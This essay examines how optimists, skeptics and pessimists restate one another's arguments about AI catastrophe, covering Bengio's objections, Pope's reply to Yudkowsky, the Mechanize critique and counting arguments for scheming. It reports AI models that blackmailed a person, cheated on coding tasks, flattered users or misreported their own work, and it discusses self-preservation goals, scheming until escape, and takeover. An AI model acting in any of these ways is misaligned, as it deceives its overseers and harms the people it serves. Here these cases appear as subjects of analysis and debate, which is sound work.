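Swoboda and colleagues say they weren't aiming at "exegetic accuracy" and don't attribute the premises to anyone in particular. They therefore can't claim that critics would accept the wording, and they invite others to improve it. Eric Schmidt, one of the people they quote, had already changed his view. In 2016, when he was at Google's parent company Alphabet, he asked whether people wouldn't notice a hostile AI and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was warning of existential risk, mainly from malicious use.

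### Bengio's thirteen objections

Yoshua Bengio published a list of objections he had met during a year of public debates about AI risk, many with his friend Yann LeCun, a prominent skeptic. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio (2024) addresses "those who" believe each one. His earlier *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* is a dialogue in which someone who thinks nobody should worry asks the questions.

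| Objection | Bengio's main reply |
|---|---|
| Human-level AI is impossible or centuries away | A system's abilities matter, not whether it thinks as people do |
| It is many decades away | Nobody can rule out an early arrival, and laws and treaties take years |
| AI may match people but won't far exceed them | Matching the best AI researchers is enough, since one company could run hundreds of thousands of copies |
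| Superhuman AI will be kind to us | A system that wants to stay switched on has reason to control people or get rid of them |
| Companies will build only well-behaved AI, and existing laws are enough | Profit and safety can conflict, and a superhuman system would find loopholes |
| Slowing down would delay the benefits | A later cure for cancer is better than a risk of everyone dying |
| Talk of catastrophe harms work on present human-rights problems | Both groups want regulation and should unite |
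| China would gain if the West slowed down | Uncontrolled AI would threaten both sides |
| Treaties won't work | Chips that run only approved code might make compliance easier to check |
| The genie is out of the bottle | Regulation could still make a catastrophe less likely |
| Open-source AI is the solution | Attackers may have the advantage, and nobody can fix a model after releasing it openly |
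| Worrying about AI is falling for Pascal's wager | Researchers' estimates of around 5% aren't tiny |
| Nobody can quantify the risk | Expert judgment and non-numerical arguments still count |

Six of the thirteen arguments, from the downsides of delay to open source, are mainly about what to do about AI risk. People can accept them and still be as worried as Bengio. For example, someone who fears a catastrophe may also believe that treaties will fail, and be more worried as a result.

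Two of the other objections can be compared with what real people have said. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told *El País* in April 2024 that AI destroying humanity was very unlikely. Of a superintelligent system, she said, "I don't believe that it wouldn't care about our values." Bengio's heading about kindness is fairly close to this but more hopeful, since an AI could respect a rule against killing everyone without being kind. His reply focuses on how a system might acquire a goal of self-preservation, perhaps from the few people who would welcome AI rulers. Mitchell seems to think that a superintelligent system would care about human values *because* it was so intelligent, much as Müller and Cannon argued. Bengio doesn't address this argument, though he warns against assuming that AI will share human instincts.

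The objection about well-behaved corporate AI leaves out more of the skeptics' case. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, explained why he was optimistic in the newsletter issue *Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists*. He expected people to notice problems in advance and solve them, "because nobody wants to build unaligned AI." He didn't mention existing laws there. He thought the crux was whether researchers would solve the problems or only apply temporary fixes that fail on more capable systems.

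Part of Bengio's answer addresses this crux. He imagines developers who give an AI a main goal G and a safety specification S, written in ordinary language. All goes well if the AI can easily reach G under every reading of S. Otherwise, it will look for a reading that satisfies the words of S while defeating their purpose, as lawyers do with tax law. Legislators keep patching laws after companies find loopholes, but Bengio doubts that people will get many chances to patch the loopholes a superhuman AI finds. This is a good argument against relying on repeated fixes. His examples of fossil fuels and thalidomide are less useful against Shah, because those companies harmed others for profit, while a company that lost control of its AI would be among the victims.

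Bengio's answer to the Pascal's wager objection works only for people who already accept his numbers. Expected loss is probability times the size of the loss, so a big enough loss can seem to justify action however improbable it is. Bengio replies that the median AI researcher in a December 2023 survey gave a 5% chance of extinction-level harm. A skeptic whose estimate is one in five million, as Thorstad's was, has no reason to use that figure. In answering the complaint about distraction, Bengio also says the stakes would demand attention "even if it were a low-probability event," which is close to the reasoning these critics distrust.

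Bengio rarely says who holds an objection, so readers can't easily check his wording. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) was easier to check because it paraphrased 22 critiques by a single named skeptic before answering them. Bengio also says that many of the "no worry" arguments he has heard are intuitions of people who feel certain, with no convincing chain of reasoning, a description few skeptics would accept. The year of debate had shown him the variety of views he was arguing against but hadn't changed his conclusion.

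### A deliberate strawman of the optimist

In the LessWrong post *My mental model of AI optimist opinions*, the writer took a mental model of the optimists who frequent such forums, "cranked it up to 11," and called the result a sort of strawman. The writer disagreed with every sentence and wanted optimists to correct the post.

The speaker in this monologue believes that AI will soon surpass humanity in every way and that its influence so far is basically fine. Developers train models on human culture, the speaker argues, so people can control them by asking for good behavior, giving examples and ranking the results. If new training methods were going to break alignment, OpenAI's o1, a model that works through a problem before answering, would have shown signs of it. If anything goes wrong, researchers can read the networks' minds. The speaker says people who warn of catastrophe tell unfalsifiable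 stories that encourage society to regulate AI by force.

A reader asked why the writer hadn't built a steelman, which the reader thought would model a real optimist better and be easier for an optimist to discuss. The writer replied that strawmen and steelmen are the same thing, and that using the ruder term, "strawman", keeps people from overrating the result. The reader objected that strong words such as "clearly" and "in every way" made the opening sentence needlessly hard to accept.

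The writer is right that both kinds of text come from an outsider's imagination, and that calling one a steelman doesn't make it accurate. But the reader's suggestion would have improved the test. An optimist who believes AI will surpass people at most work within twenty years has to reject the post's first sentence, and the writer then can't tell whether the optimist is rejecting the idea itself or only the exaggeration.

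One optimist did answer, calling the post a caricature of their opinions, "but not utterly deranged." Their main reasons for optimism were that alignment may not require capturing all the complexity of human values, and that AI control works surprisingly well. In AI safety, "control" usually means precautions meant to keep a system from doing harm even if it has bad goals. The monologue includes a rough version of the first reason, in its claim that examples and feedback are enough, but omits the second because its speaker assumes that the systems will have good goals. The request for corrections therefore produced an optimist's own account of what the post got wrong, which Bengio's list doesn't contain.

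The part about unfalsifiable stories was more accurate. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), writing for the AI company Mechanize, titled their answer to critics *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. The line about new training methods has held up poorly. OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model misreported its own work, so an optimist writing today would need to explain such failures rather than deny that they happen.

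*Knocking Down My AI Optimist Strawman*, a follow-up by the same writer, answers the monologue sentence by sentence. The writer mostly doesn't see current models moving toward curing aging or building fusion plants, and thinks they largely copy what people already know. The writer's long-term worry is that automated weapons may remove states' need for soldiers, which has forced them to treat people decently. The writer is hard to place in either camp, arguing against the optimist but sharing a skeptic's doubts about present-day AI.

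### Shapira's preparation for Robin Hanson

Before a two-hour debate with the skeptic Robin Hanson, Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*, tried to predict what Hanson would say. He read nearly everything Hanson had written about AI doom and played Hanson's part in what he called an elaborate ideological Turing test exercise. In *Robin Hanson and Liron Shapira Debate AI X-Risk*, Shapira put his own probability of doom at around 50% and Hanson's below 1%.

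In *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis*, Shapira admitted that the exercise hadn't let him "fully anticipate the real Robin's answers." Caplan's version of the test uses a panel of judges, and Shapira doesn't mention one. But predicting a person's answers and then hearing them is still a demanding check, because imitating the person's tone well isn't enough to pass it. Shapira found that most of his guests had only a few beliefs supporting their position, while Hanson had a network of them.

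Readers can check two of Shapira's claims about Hanson against Hanson's own writing. One is that Hanson gets such a low number by multiplying the probabilities of seven assumptions as if they were independent. If each has a 50% chance, the result is 0.5⁷, or about 0.8%. Shapira calls this a known trick. He says that if an AI has improved by orders of magnitude and has goals at odds with human values, monitoring has probably failed already, so the assumption that monitoring fails isn't independent of the others.

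Hanson (2023) wrote in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* that the scenario "stacks up too many unlikely assumptions," but he judged their likelihood from experience with related technologies. He considered three things rare: very sudden advances, technologies that improve abilities across the board, and powerful technologies that stay secret within a single project for long. If each has a 10% chance and they are independent, all three occur together 0.1% of the time. Suppose Shapira is right that they go together, so that the first has a 10% chance and each of the others rises to 30% once the earlier ones have happened. The result is still only 0.9%, and it doesn't yet account for whether the AI becomes an agent, whether its values change and whether its owners notice. So Shapira reported the structure of the argument correctly but made it easier to answer by using coin flips where Hanson had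 used rare events. Hanson's "much less than one percent" also applied only to one scenario, in which a single project's AI grows very powerful while its goals change radically, and not to AI disasters in general.

Shapira's other claim is that in Hanson's main scenario, something "in the near future" cuts the world economy's doubling time from 15 years to two months. In a passage that *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes, Hanson also starts from 15 years and expects the economy to then double "every few months or faster," but he puts the change "sometime in the next few centuries," and only if past trends continue. "Near future" is probably a slip, since Shapira correctly presents Hanson as having very long timelines elsewhere in his analysis.

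Hanson also expects the transition to last roughly a decade, which helps to explain why he would wait for economic warning signs. An economy that doubles every 15 years grows by 4.7% a year, while one that doubles every two months becomes 64 times larger in a year. If the doubling time fell at a steady rate over ten years, it would halve about every 18 months, and economists would see extraordinary growth with most of the decade still left. Shapira answers that noticing may not be enough. Tigers that saw the Industrial Revolution begin would have had decades of warning, but tigers need far longer to evolve.

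Shapira sometimes argued against arguments he had invented for Hanson, and at least one was much easier to answer than Hanson's actual view. He imagined Hanson saying in 1970 that humans play chess well because they write books and learn from one another, then refuted this with AlphaZero, a program that learned the game from its rules alone. But by Shapira's own account, Hanson accepts that machines can quickly overtake people at particular skills, such as flying a fighter plane, and doubts only that there is a general ability that a single system could increase in the same way.

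The debate seems to have improved Shapira's understanding. He spent five hours reviewing it and identified two cruxes: whether a single mind can become vastly better than people at reaching goals, and whether economic data will give enough warning. Shapira (2026) still argued in *Will AI actually destroy humanity* that AI will likely doom us to extinction.

### Answers for readers of a book

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published a large set of answers online to accompany their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title states its thesis. In *Are you just pessimistic?*, they explain that people keep asking them the same questions and that they wanted a place to store their answers. Readers can submit further questions. Many of the objections therefore presumably come from people who held them.

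The objection Yudkowsky and Soares answer at greatest length there comes from an imagined reader who has heard hopeful stories from optimists and frightening ones from them, and concludes that the probability of catastrophe should be somewhere in the middle. They reply that counting stories proves nothing, since anyone could fill a book with accounts of how, in two hundred years, the world came to have exactly eight whales, all purple. That outcome is too specific to expect unless something powerful is aiming for it, and they think the same is true of a future in which superintelligent AI is good for people.

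Hanson could use the same illustration against them. He thinks catastrophe is the overly specific story, because it needs a sudden advance inside one secretive project whose owners fail to notice what is happening. The whale example is a reason not to average stories, but it doesn't establish which future is the narrow one. Yudkowsky and Soares think the good future is narrow because current methods give people little ability to choose what an AI aims for and most possible aims are bad, a claim optimists dispute.

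The imagined reader is also hardly a skeptic. Yudkowsky and Soares say that fifty-fifty odds would be "way more than sufficient" to justify an aggressive international response, so this reader already accepts enough to support what they want governments to do. Someone who put the odds at 1% would have a different complaint. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that their answers "all echo each other." That makes sense if most hopeful scenarios contain the same mistake, but it also means that objections made for quite different reasons tend to get the same reply.

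### Skeptics missing from these attempts

Some skeptics think the case for worry keeps changing. Barnett and colleagues complained that they could find "no single text that unifies the AI safety community" and so had no standard argument to answer. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum describes similar trouble, citing a count of five clusters of alignment researchers. Some of these researchers worry about today's language models, and others about designs nobody has built yet. The post also reports that two critics find it suspicious when people offer many different arguments for the same danger.

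None of the five attempts raises the variety of arguments for AI risk as an objection, perhaps because each writer regards one particular argument as the standard one. Variety isn't a fault in itself, since there may be many routes to disaster, as Soares believes. It becomes suspicious if new arguments appear only after critics have defeated the old ones, and nobody lowers their estimate of the risk in the meantime. Historians of the debate could check whether this has happened.

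The skeptic who distrusts long forecasts because earlier predictions of doom failed is missing too. The last objection Bengio answers comes closest, but it comes from people who want reliable numbers, and he offers them a survey of experts. Someone who thinks experts have a poor record of predicting catastrophe would see the survey as another such prediction.

Some people expect AI systems to gain power over humanity and wouldn't necessarily call that a catastrophe. Tarsney took this possibility seriously when he reviewed Carlsmith's report. Bengio mentions people who would welcome AI overlords, but only as a possible source of dangerous goals. He doesn't ask what their reasons are or whether any of those reasons are good.

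## The case for worry as written by optimists and skeptics

When optimists and skeptics state the case for worry in order to answer it, they often choose Eliezer Yudkowsky's version, which is among the most extreme. In 2023 he argued on the podcast *Bankless* that AI was nearly certain to end humanity. Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of doom at around 5%, answered him in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (Pope, 2023).

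Robin Hanson warned that small groups with counterintuitive beliefs develop their own language, which skeptical outsiders seldom learn, so the outsiders attack the conclusion without addressing the specific arguments. Pope heeded this warning and hoped to do better as an insider. He went through the interview in order, gave most of the claims a heading in his own words, usually quoted the passage, and then objected.

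### The width of mind space

Yudkowsky asked his listeners to picture all possible minds as a giant sphere, with every human in "one tiny corner" of it. He said people are all "the same make and model of car" in slightly different colors.

Pope quoted the passage and called it extremely misleading. Real data rarely fill the space available to them. Finding a point in a room takes three coordinates, but if the point lies on a thread wound through the room, its distance along the thread is enough, so the thread's intrinsic dimension is one. Pope thinks the powerful minds people could build soon also occupy a very thin part of the space of possible minds. He argues that few learning processes work well, and that both the brain and the best AI systems learn mostly by prediction and to a lesser extent from reward. Developers also take most of their training data from human writing, which makes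 the systems more like people.

He cited an experiment in which researchers trained an image classifier by adjusting only 40 parameters in a network of nearly 30 million. The result suggests that training needs to adjust far fewer parameters than a network has, but it is weak evidence about values. Even if each of the 40 parameters had only two settings, they would allow about 1.1 trillion combinations, and an image classifier has no goals to compare with ours.

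The quotation is accurate, but Pope doesn't say what Yudkowsky wanted the sphere to prove. Yudkowsky's claim about all possible minds could be true even if companies only ever build a small and rather human part of them. A reader who answered the essay point by point thought the two pictures hardly conflicted, because calling all humans one model of car already implies that they differ in few ways. Pope replied that he was stressing the importance of training data, which could bring AI systems close to people in values and behavior without copying the brain's quirks. On that point he does disagree with Yudkowsky, regardless of the sphere's size. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, segyges makes a related complaint about arguments from the number of possibilities, noting that autocorrect works without checking every possible option.

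### The analogy with evolution

Pope paraphrased more when he covered evolution. In his summary, Yudkowsky holds that "hill-climbing" methods, which improve a system in small steps, can't point an AI's abilities in any particular direction. The main evidence is that evolution selected humans for inclusive genetic fitness (roughly, how many copies of their genes they pass on, counting those that relatives carry), yet people don't make that their goal. Pope did quote Yudkowsky's illustration that people evolved to want things like honey and cooked gazelle, but ice cream, which came later, suited their taste buds better than anything their ancestors had known.

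The paraphrase is stronger than what Yudkowsky had written elsewhere. In a numbered list of reasons to expect catastrophe, he said that optimizing for an exact goal "doesn't produce inner optimization in that direction". This means that a system may not end up wanting what its developers trained it to pursue, not that training has no useful influence on what it wants.

Pope objected that the analogy compares the wrong things. Any learner, he argued, has three levels:

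| Level | In humans | In AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Sets up the learning process | Genome | Training code |
| Stores what the learner has learned | Connections between neurons | Weights |
| Applies it to the present situation | Activity of neurons | Activations |

Evolution works on the first level and barely affects the second, whereas AI training changes the second directly. Pope therefore likened our ancestors and modern people to two separate training runs on different data, which would naturally turn out differently, rather than to one trained system that started to misbehave in a new place. Modern people like ice cream because eating it sets off their reward circuits. His lesson was "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions", though he admitted that this isn't easy when developers don't know exactly what their reward functions reward.

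The point-by-point reader accepted this account of ice cream as basically Yudkowsky's own, but thought it left out the difficulty. Rewards for eating honey and gazelle fit the rules "seek nourishing food" and "seek sugar, fat and salt" equally well. The two rules lead to different choices only once ice cream exists, so a developer could reward only good actions and still teach the wrong rule. Pope's objection weakens evolution as evidence of how far AI systems will stray from their training, but this problem can arise whenever a system learns from a limited set of examples.

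### What Yudkowsky answered

Yudkowsky's first comment on Pope's essay began "This is kinda long." He asked for the strongest point and wondered why Pope had answered a simplified presentation rather than the detailed arguments Yudkowsky had published elsewhere. In a later comment he called the interview "off-the-cuff", meant for a lay audience, and suggested that Pope pick an item from his numbered list. Pope had already answered the list's item on evolution in an earlier post, but in seven months that post had drawn less than 5% as many comments as the new essay drew in a day. Critics who want a discussion therefore have some reason to answer the popular version of an argument even when they know a more careful one.

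Pope named the point he was most confident about, and said he would most like an answer about evolution. Yudkowsky responded only to the first, which concerned his claim in the interview that current AI doesn't get "smarter as you run it", as people do over their lifetimes. Pope had taken this to be about training and replied that models do get smarter as developers train them. Yudkowsky answered that Pope had "straightforwardly completely misunderstood" him, since he had meant that GPT-4 doesn't get smarter each time somebody uses it.

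Pope added the correction to his essay and admitted that it was consistent with Yudkowsky's earlier writing. He then argued that the corrected claim was also wrong, because developers could let a model keep learning while people use it, and some researchers have built systems that do this without making them massively more efficient at learning from data. This objection was better than his first, and he found it because Yudkowsky had told him what the sentence meant.

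Pope had printed the whole sentence, including the comparison with human lifetimes, and still misread it, but quoting at length let other people check his interpretation. The clearest example is his response to Yudkowsky's claim that it would be hard to align an AI on the task of copying a strawberry down to the cellular level without destroying the world. Pope objected that nobody could raise a human who valued only duplicating a strawberry. One reader replied that copying the strawberry was just an instruction, and that the value Yudkowsky cared about was not destroying the world. The quoted passage supports this reader, although "align an AI on a task" is loose enough to explain Pope's interpretation.

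In the same passage, Yudkowsky conceded that he wouldn't call it difficult to align an AI "with our basic notions of morality." Pope quoted the remark without comment, then wrote the paraphrase in which training can't point an AI in any particular direction. The point-by-point reader explained that the remark fits Yudkowsky's pessimism because, even if an AI imitates ordinary morality well, that won't protect anyone once people use it to make very large changes to the world. Pope's paraphrase leaves out both the concession and its limits.

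Transcribing the interview also helped Pope notice a second reading of a passage about building rockets. He couldn't tell whether Yudkowsky was talking about his own mistakes or the optimists', so he answered both readings.

The exchange improved Pope's understanding, and he thanked Yudkowsky for clarifying his perspective. One person who later reviewed the essay said it had strongly lowered their estimate of the chance of doom. A commenter said their own estimate had dropped slightly because of how Yudkowsky had dismissed the essay.

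### The Mechanize founders and the book

Barnett and two colleagues chose *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, as the closest thing to a canonical case for doom. The three founded Mechanize, an AI company, and they open their essay by saying that critics think their work will destroy the world. Yudkowsky and Soares want to halt work toward superintelligence, which would probably hurt an AI company's business. This interest, which the essay doesn't discuss, is a good reason to check its summary against the book.

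In Barnett and colleagues' summary, AI systems trained with methods like today's will have preferences very different from ours and, once they are more powerful than people, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. The book's own thesis, which segyges quotes, applies to any superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" and "anything remotely like the present understanding of AI". Barnett and colleagues keep the condition about techniques, which the book's title drops, but omit the one about understanding, so their readers may not realize that Yudkowsky and Soares allow for a better science of AI that would make survival possible.

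The summary also doesn't explain why everyone would die. *More Was Possible*, Asterisk's review of the book, argues that whatever the AI wants, keeping people alive won't be the most efficient way to get it. Without this step, a skeptic may wonder why a powerful AI with strange interests wouldn't ignore us.

Barnett and colleagues quote generously from the book and its online supplement, but one of the quotations undermines their commentary. Yudkowsky and Soares write in the supplement that AI systems steer in alien directions "that only mostly coincide with helpfulness," which implies that most conversations with chatbots should go well. Barnett and colleagues nevertheless claim that the theory "would most naturally predict" that people would by now be catching AI systems plotting to kill everyone. S.K., who defends the book, replied in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* that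 systems unaware that they could escape or take over the world might not try.

That reply explains why nobody has found such plots, but it also makes the theory harder to test. Barnett and colleagues compare the situation to a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The cookies could be part of a plan to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence. This is a fair warning against unfounded suspicion, but we know a lot about coworkers' motives because we are people too, and the two sides disagree about how much of that knowledge carries over to AI. Defenders of the pessimists add that the optimists' view is equally hard to test. If both sides expect AI systems to be capable and mostly helpful until shortly before any takeover, nothing that happens earlier can refute either side.

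Barnett and colleagues have a stronger objection to the supplement's six examples of alien behavior, which include a model that blackmailed someone, one that cheated on coding tasks, one that called itself "MechaHitler", and a version of ChatGPT that flattered users excessively. They argue that these are all human vices, and rare ones in AI systems, so a theory of "human drives" explains them better. This is a good argument against calling the behavior "alien" but a weaker one against worry, since an AI with superhuman abilities that blackmails people could be dangerous even if its motives are human.

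They repeat Pope's point that evolution shapes only the genome, while training adjusts the whole network. Their own example is that children who grow up in a culture that considers lending at interest immoral will very reliably come to consider it immoral. On this view, people become what they are trained to be, and AI systems would too.

Barnett and colleagues represent the book most faithfully on whether humanity gets only one try. They quote its argument that engineers must align an AI before it is strong enough to kill everyone, and that their methods must then work the first time after it is. They object that AI systems will pass through a long middle stage in which, like Microsoft, they would be hard to shut down but couldn't easily take over the world. During that stage, they argue, people can find and fix faults, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. The case of GPT-6.1 Astra gives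 this argument mixed support, since a newer model behaved worse but OpenAI noticed before releasing it.

Barnett and colleagues also report how Yudkowsky and Soares answer the idea that slow progress would help. If you enslaved young dragons, the two write, it wouldn't matter how slowly they grew up, because the adults would look at each other, nod and roast you. Barnett and colleagues dismiss the comparison partly because dragons don't exist. This misses the point that training weak dragons might not tell you how strong ones will behave when they can win. Their other reply, that developers have already made AI systems safer step by step, is more relevant, but that experience all comes from systems too weak to take over.

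Barnett and colleagues call the book closer to theology than science because they think it develops untestable theories about idealized, enormously powerful beings and explains its concepts through allegory. S.K., who defends the book, concedes that Yudkowsky's love of metaphors is an "unfortunate quirk" that harms how people perceive the arguments, but says it does not make them less relevant to reality.

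### An argument or a worldview

Sigal Samuel, a journalist trained in philosophy, wrote in her Vox article *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They're selling a worldview* that reading the book reminded her of the drawing that can look like either a rabbit or a duck. She found both the pessimists and those who think of AI as a normal technology, like electricity, compelling when she read them, but she struggled to take both views seriously at once.

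Samuel interviewed Yudkowsky and Soares, so she could report what they told her as well as what they had published. Soares put the odds of extinction "above 95 percent" and objected to calling this a "risk". He said that people whose car is heading for a cliff don't discuss "gravity risk". Yudkowsky has put the odds of extinction at 99.5 percent.

Samuel also includes a point that Barnett and colleagues leave out, which is that Yudkowsky thinks aligning a superintelligence is possible in principle. He wants people to have one eventually, because he sees no other way for humanity to colonize the galaxies, and he started out trying to speed up its creation. Samuel explains his change of mind through the book's claim that companies grow AI systems instead of building them, so nobody knows exactly how they work. Chatbots have led some users into psychosis, although nobody trained them to do so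 and ChatGPT will agree that it shouldn't. This account makes Yudkowsky's pessimism easier to understand than a bare prediction of doom would.

Samuel summarizes what the two men want more briefly, writing that they would stop all efforts to build superintelligence, "including by bombing the data centers" if necessary. According to S.K., the last chapters of the book argue for international coordination to keep anyone from building superintelligence before alignment is solved. Samuel mentions the most violent means of enforcement but not the coordination, so readers could think the two men favor attacks by anyone who is worried enough.

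Samuel uses "worldview" to mean a set of assumptions, ways of interpreting evidence, predictions and values that support one another. The idea helps explain why the same six examples of bad chatbot behavior look alien to Yudkowsky and Soares and human to Barnett and colleagues. But the headline goes further than the article. Samuel calls many of the book's arguments "alarmingly compelling", so she evidently thinks it does contain arguments, and she describes both camps as having worldviews. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept most of her summary and still reject the headline.

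A worldview can also contain an argument whose parts people can judge separately, unlike the duck-rabbit drawing, which they see as either a duck or a rabbit. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's premises largely accepted the first half of his argument and doubted the second.

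## Restatements that the people described rejected

Yudkowsky pointed out that Pope had misread a sentence, and Pope corrected the mistake. A dispute over a restatement is harder to sort out when the critic understood the claim and then improved it, because the critic may have answered, or even accepted, a position the other person never took.

Sometimes the person described objects only to a label. Rohin Shah drafted a summary of a dialogue between Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo, and described one of Yudkowsky's points as his "main argument". Yudkowsky asked people to stop using that phrase unless he had used it himself, because he had tailored his answers to Ngo's questions. He was happy with "his argument in the dialogue with Richard Ngo". Shah thought this was fair, but still wanted to know what Yudkowsky's main argument was, if he had one.

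### The objection to steelmanning

In *ITT-passing and civility are good; "charity" is bad; steelmanning is niche* (2022), Rob Bensinger collected several years of complaints about steelmanning, his own and other people's. He thinks steelmanning is useful for a few purposes but doesn't want people to use it in most arguments. He would rather they try to learn about the topic, look for cruxes and try to pass each other's ideological Turing tests (ITTs). To pass his version of the test, a person must correctly describe someone else's beliefs and reasoning but needn't match their jargon or speech patterns. A good mimic who didn't understand the reasons would therefore fail.

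Bensinger mainly argues that what a person believes is a question of fact. He compares steelmanning to treating this question as a game in which every player should get a fair number of points. Replacing a person's belief with a better one hides the original mistake, which makes it harder to learn from the mistake or to understand why the person acts as they do. Suppose the head of an AI company says that a sufficiently intelligent system will be kind, and a sympathetic listener takes this to mean that training on human writing will give the system human values. The listener will then expect the company to choose its training data carefully, even though its head sees no need to.

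Bensinger distrusts the word "charity" even more, because people use it both for being friendly and for having accurate beliefs about others. These aims can conflict, since an accurate account of someone's view may have to include its least plausible parts, which a friendly reply may have to pass over. He also points out that someone can write a good steelman and openly say that the original claim is false.

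Yudkowsky had made a similar objection in a comment on a 2016 post by the blogger Ozy Brennan, which Bensinger quotes. He said that people steelman to work out what a smart person might have meant after hearing a garbled version of an idea, such as a media report about AI. Doing it to someone in conversation implies that they are as confused as the report. He allowed an exception when the speaker uses a steelman to reveal their own assumptions, roughly by saying "on my premises, the most plausible thing that sounds like your view is this". Someone may also grant a conclusion for a different reason and ask whether that is enough to move on, but the other person can refuse, because their exact argument may matter for what they want to say next.

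Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, wrote in 2017 that steelmanned versions of his arguments "rarely resemble my actual views." Yudkowsky added that a steelman is usually weaker than the original.

Eliezer Yudkowsky repeated his objection in a 2023 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, while discussing the release of GPT-4 as open source. A listener who commented on *In favor of steelmanning* (2023) took him to mean that he wanted people to understand what he was saying, not to interpret him charitably.

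People with unusual views have a particular reason to complain about restatements of their arguments. Anyone improving an argument has to rely on their own sense of what is plausible, so they tend to remove whatever they find strangest. With Yudkowsky, that would often be his near certainty that superintelligent AI will kill everyone, which he considers one of his most important points.

### What a steelman can find

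*On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche* (2024), a reply to Bensinger, argues that people usually care more about how the world works than about what someone else thinks of it. The writer couldn't pass an ideological Turing test for believers in extrasensory perception and doesn't have time to learn how. The writer also doesn't want critics to have to pass such a test first, because that would make it harder for them to point out mistakes.

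Steelmanning comes naturally to someone who wants to be right. If a criticism is faulty but a repaired version exposes a real weakness, a person who rebuts only the faulty version doesn't learn about that weakness. Programmers often make this kind of repair when they accept a colleague's suggestion with changes. They have no special name for it, and nobody feels insulted. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Bensinger's post, *ITT passing and civility are good; charity is bad*, made the same point about philosophy papers. When a philosopher criticizes another's paper, the commenter argued, readers mostly want to know whether the conclusion is true, so the critic should notice when a bad argument is close to a good one.

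*In favor of steelmanning* shows how this can help with an everyday decision. A friend recommends a dog to someone who is sad but doesn't like dogs. The friend says dogs are joyful, which the listener finds unconvincing, but also mentions that a dog lies next to its owner and makes the house feel less empty. The listener then realizes that they should get a cat. The friend never suggested a cat and might not agree. The post compares a steelman to fan fiction and recommends telling people that it is your own version.

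The reply to Bensinger defends steelmanning but concedes that someone who believes they are steelmanning an argument may be making it worse, and it recommends an ideological Turing test as the remedy. A commenter on *In favor of steelmanning* asked why anyone would invent a stronger version of an argument when they could look up the ones its supporters have already written. That is good advice for AI risk, where both sides have published a great deal.

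Another commenter, on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *In favor of steelmanning*, thought that a charitable person has to consider both what the other person is thinking and what else might support their position. Someone who does only the first would miss support that the other person hadn't thought of, and someone who does only the second may miss the other person's actual insight. The commenter compared this to balancing on a skateboard, where a rider can't decide in advance which way to lean.

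Most of this dispute goes away if people separate two tasks. A writer reporting what Yudkowsky believes has to include his mistakes, while a writer trying to find out whether AI is dangerous should use the best argument available, whoever thought of it. Jenner and Treutlein were doing the second when they changed Grace's definition of "goal-directed", and they told readers about the change. A writer does harm by refuting a version of an argument that he built or picked himself, then announcing that the people who hold the view have no case.

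### The counting argument for scheming

Critics accused Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, who had answered Yudkowsky's *Bankless* interview in 2023, of something like this. Their *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) examined the fear that AI systems will scheme. A scheming system has aims of its own and pretends to share its developers' aims until it can escape or gain power.

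A counting argument, as *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) explains, starts from a space that contains many more Xs than Ys. It concludes that X is much more likely, unless there is a strong reason to expect Y. Belrose and Pope took their version from Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs*:

1. A system that isn't a schemer needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward in training.
2. A schemer can earn high reward with almost any long-term goal, because whatever it wants, it has reason to behave well until training is over.
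3. So there are "more" schemers that earn high reward than non-schemers that do.
4. So, other things equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

Belrose and Pope answered with a parody about overfitting, which is when a neural network memorizes its training examples and fails on new ones. A network that has learned the real pattern must give particular answers to new questions, while an overfitted network can give any answers. By the parody's logic, there are therefore "more" overfitted networks, so training should nearly always produce one.

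They calculated this for an experiment in which researchers trained a network to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums. Even after the network has learned all 992 training problems, the number of ways to answer the remaining ones has more than 430 million digits. Almost all of those ways are badly wrong, yet networks trained on this problem do learn to add numbers they haven't seen.

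Networks can represent the bad solutions. Other researchers have deliberately trained networks that get nearly perfect scores on the training examples but do no better than chance on new ones. These bad networks lie close to the good ones that ordinary training finds. In the example that Belrose and Pope illustrate, ordinary training avoided all of them and reached 98.5% accuracy on new cases.

They blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when there is no reason to favor one. The probabilities depend on how one divides up the outcomes, so someone who divides them into "it happens" and "it doesn't" can give anything a 50% chance. The principle works for dice only because people make dice to land on each side equally often.

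They also doubt that AI systems will contain a separate goal that one could swap for another. They think a system learns many habits of behavior, and that people use the word "goal" for patterns in those habits. If so, counting possible goals is a poor way to predict what a system will do. One commenter who disliked their treatment of counting found this part much more persuasive, but objected that humans seem to have goals and certainly scheme, so they would have to explain why AI systems will be different.

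Belrose and Pope concluded that people should give the spontaneous appearance of scheming a very low probability, "perhaps 0.1%".

### Counting answers and counting settings

A toy network shows how much the result depends on what one counts. Suppose a network has 12 on-off switches and has learned every answer in its training data. There are 2³ = 8 ways to answer three yes-or-no questions it has never seen, and only one follows the rule behind the training data. If each way is equally likely, the network has a 12.5% chance of following the rule.

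If a network follows the rule whenever four of its twelve switches are in the right positions, the other eight can be set in 2⁸ = 256 ways. A network that departs from the rule has to store its three answers separately, which takes three more switches. That leaves five free, so each of the seven wrong ways to answer has 2⁵ = 32 settings, or 224 in all. The rule now has 256 of the 480 settings, so the chance that the network follows it rises to 53%.

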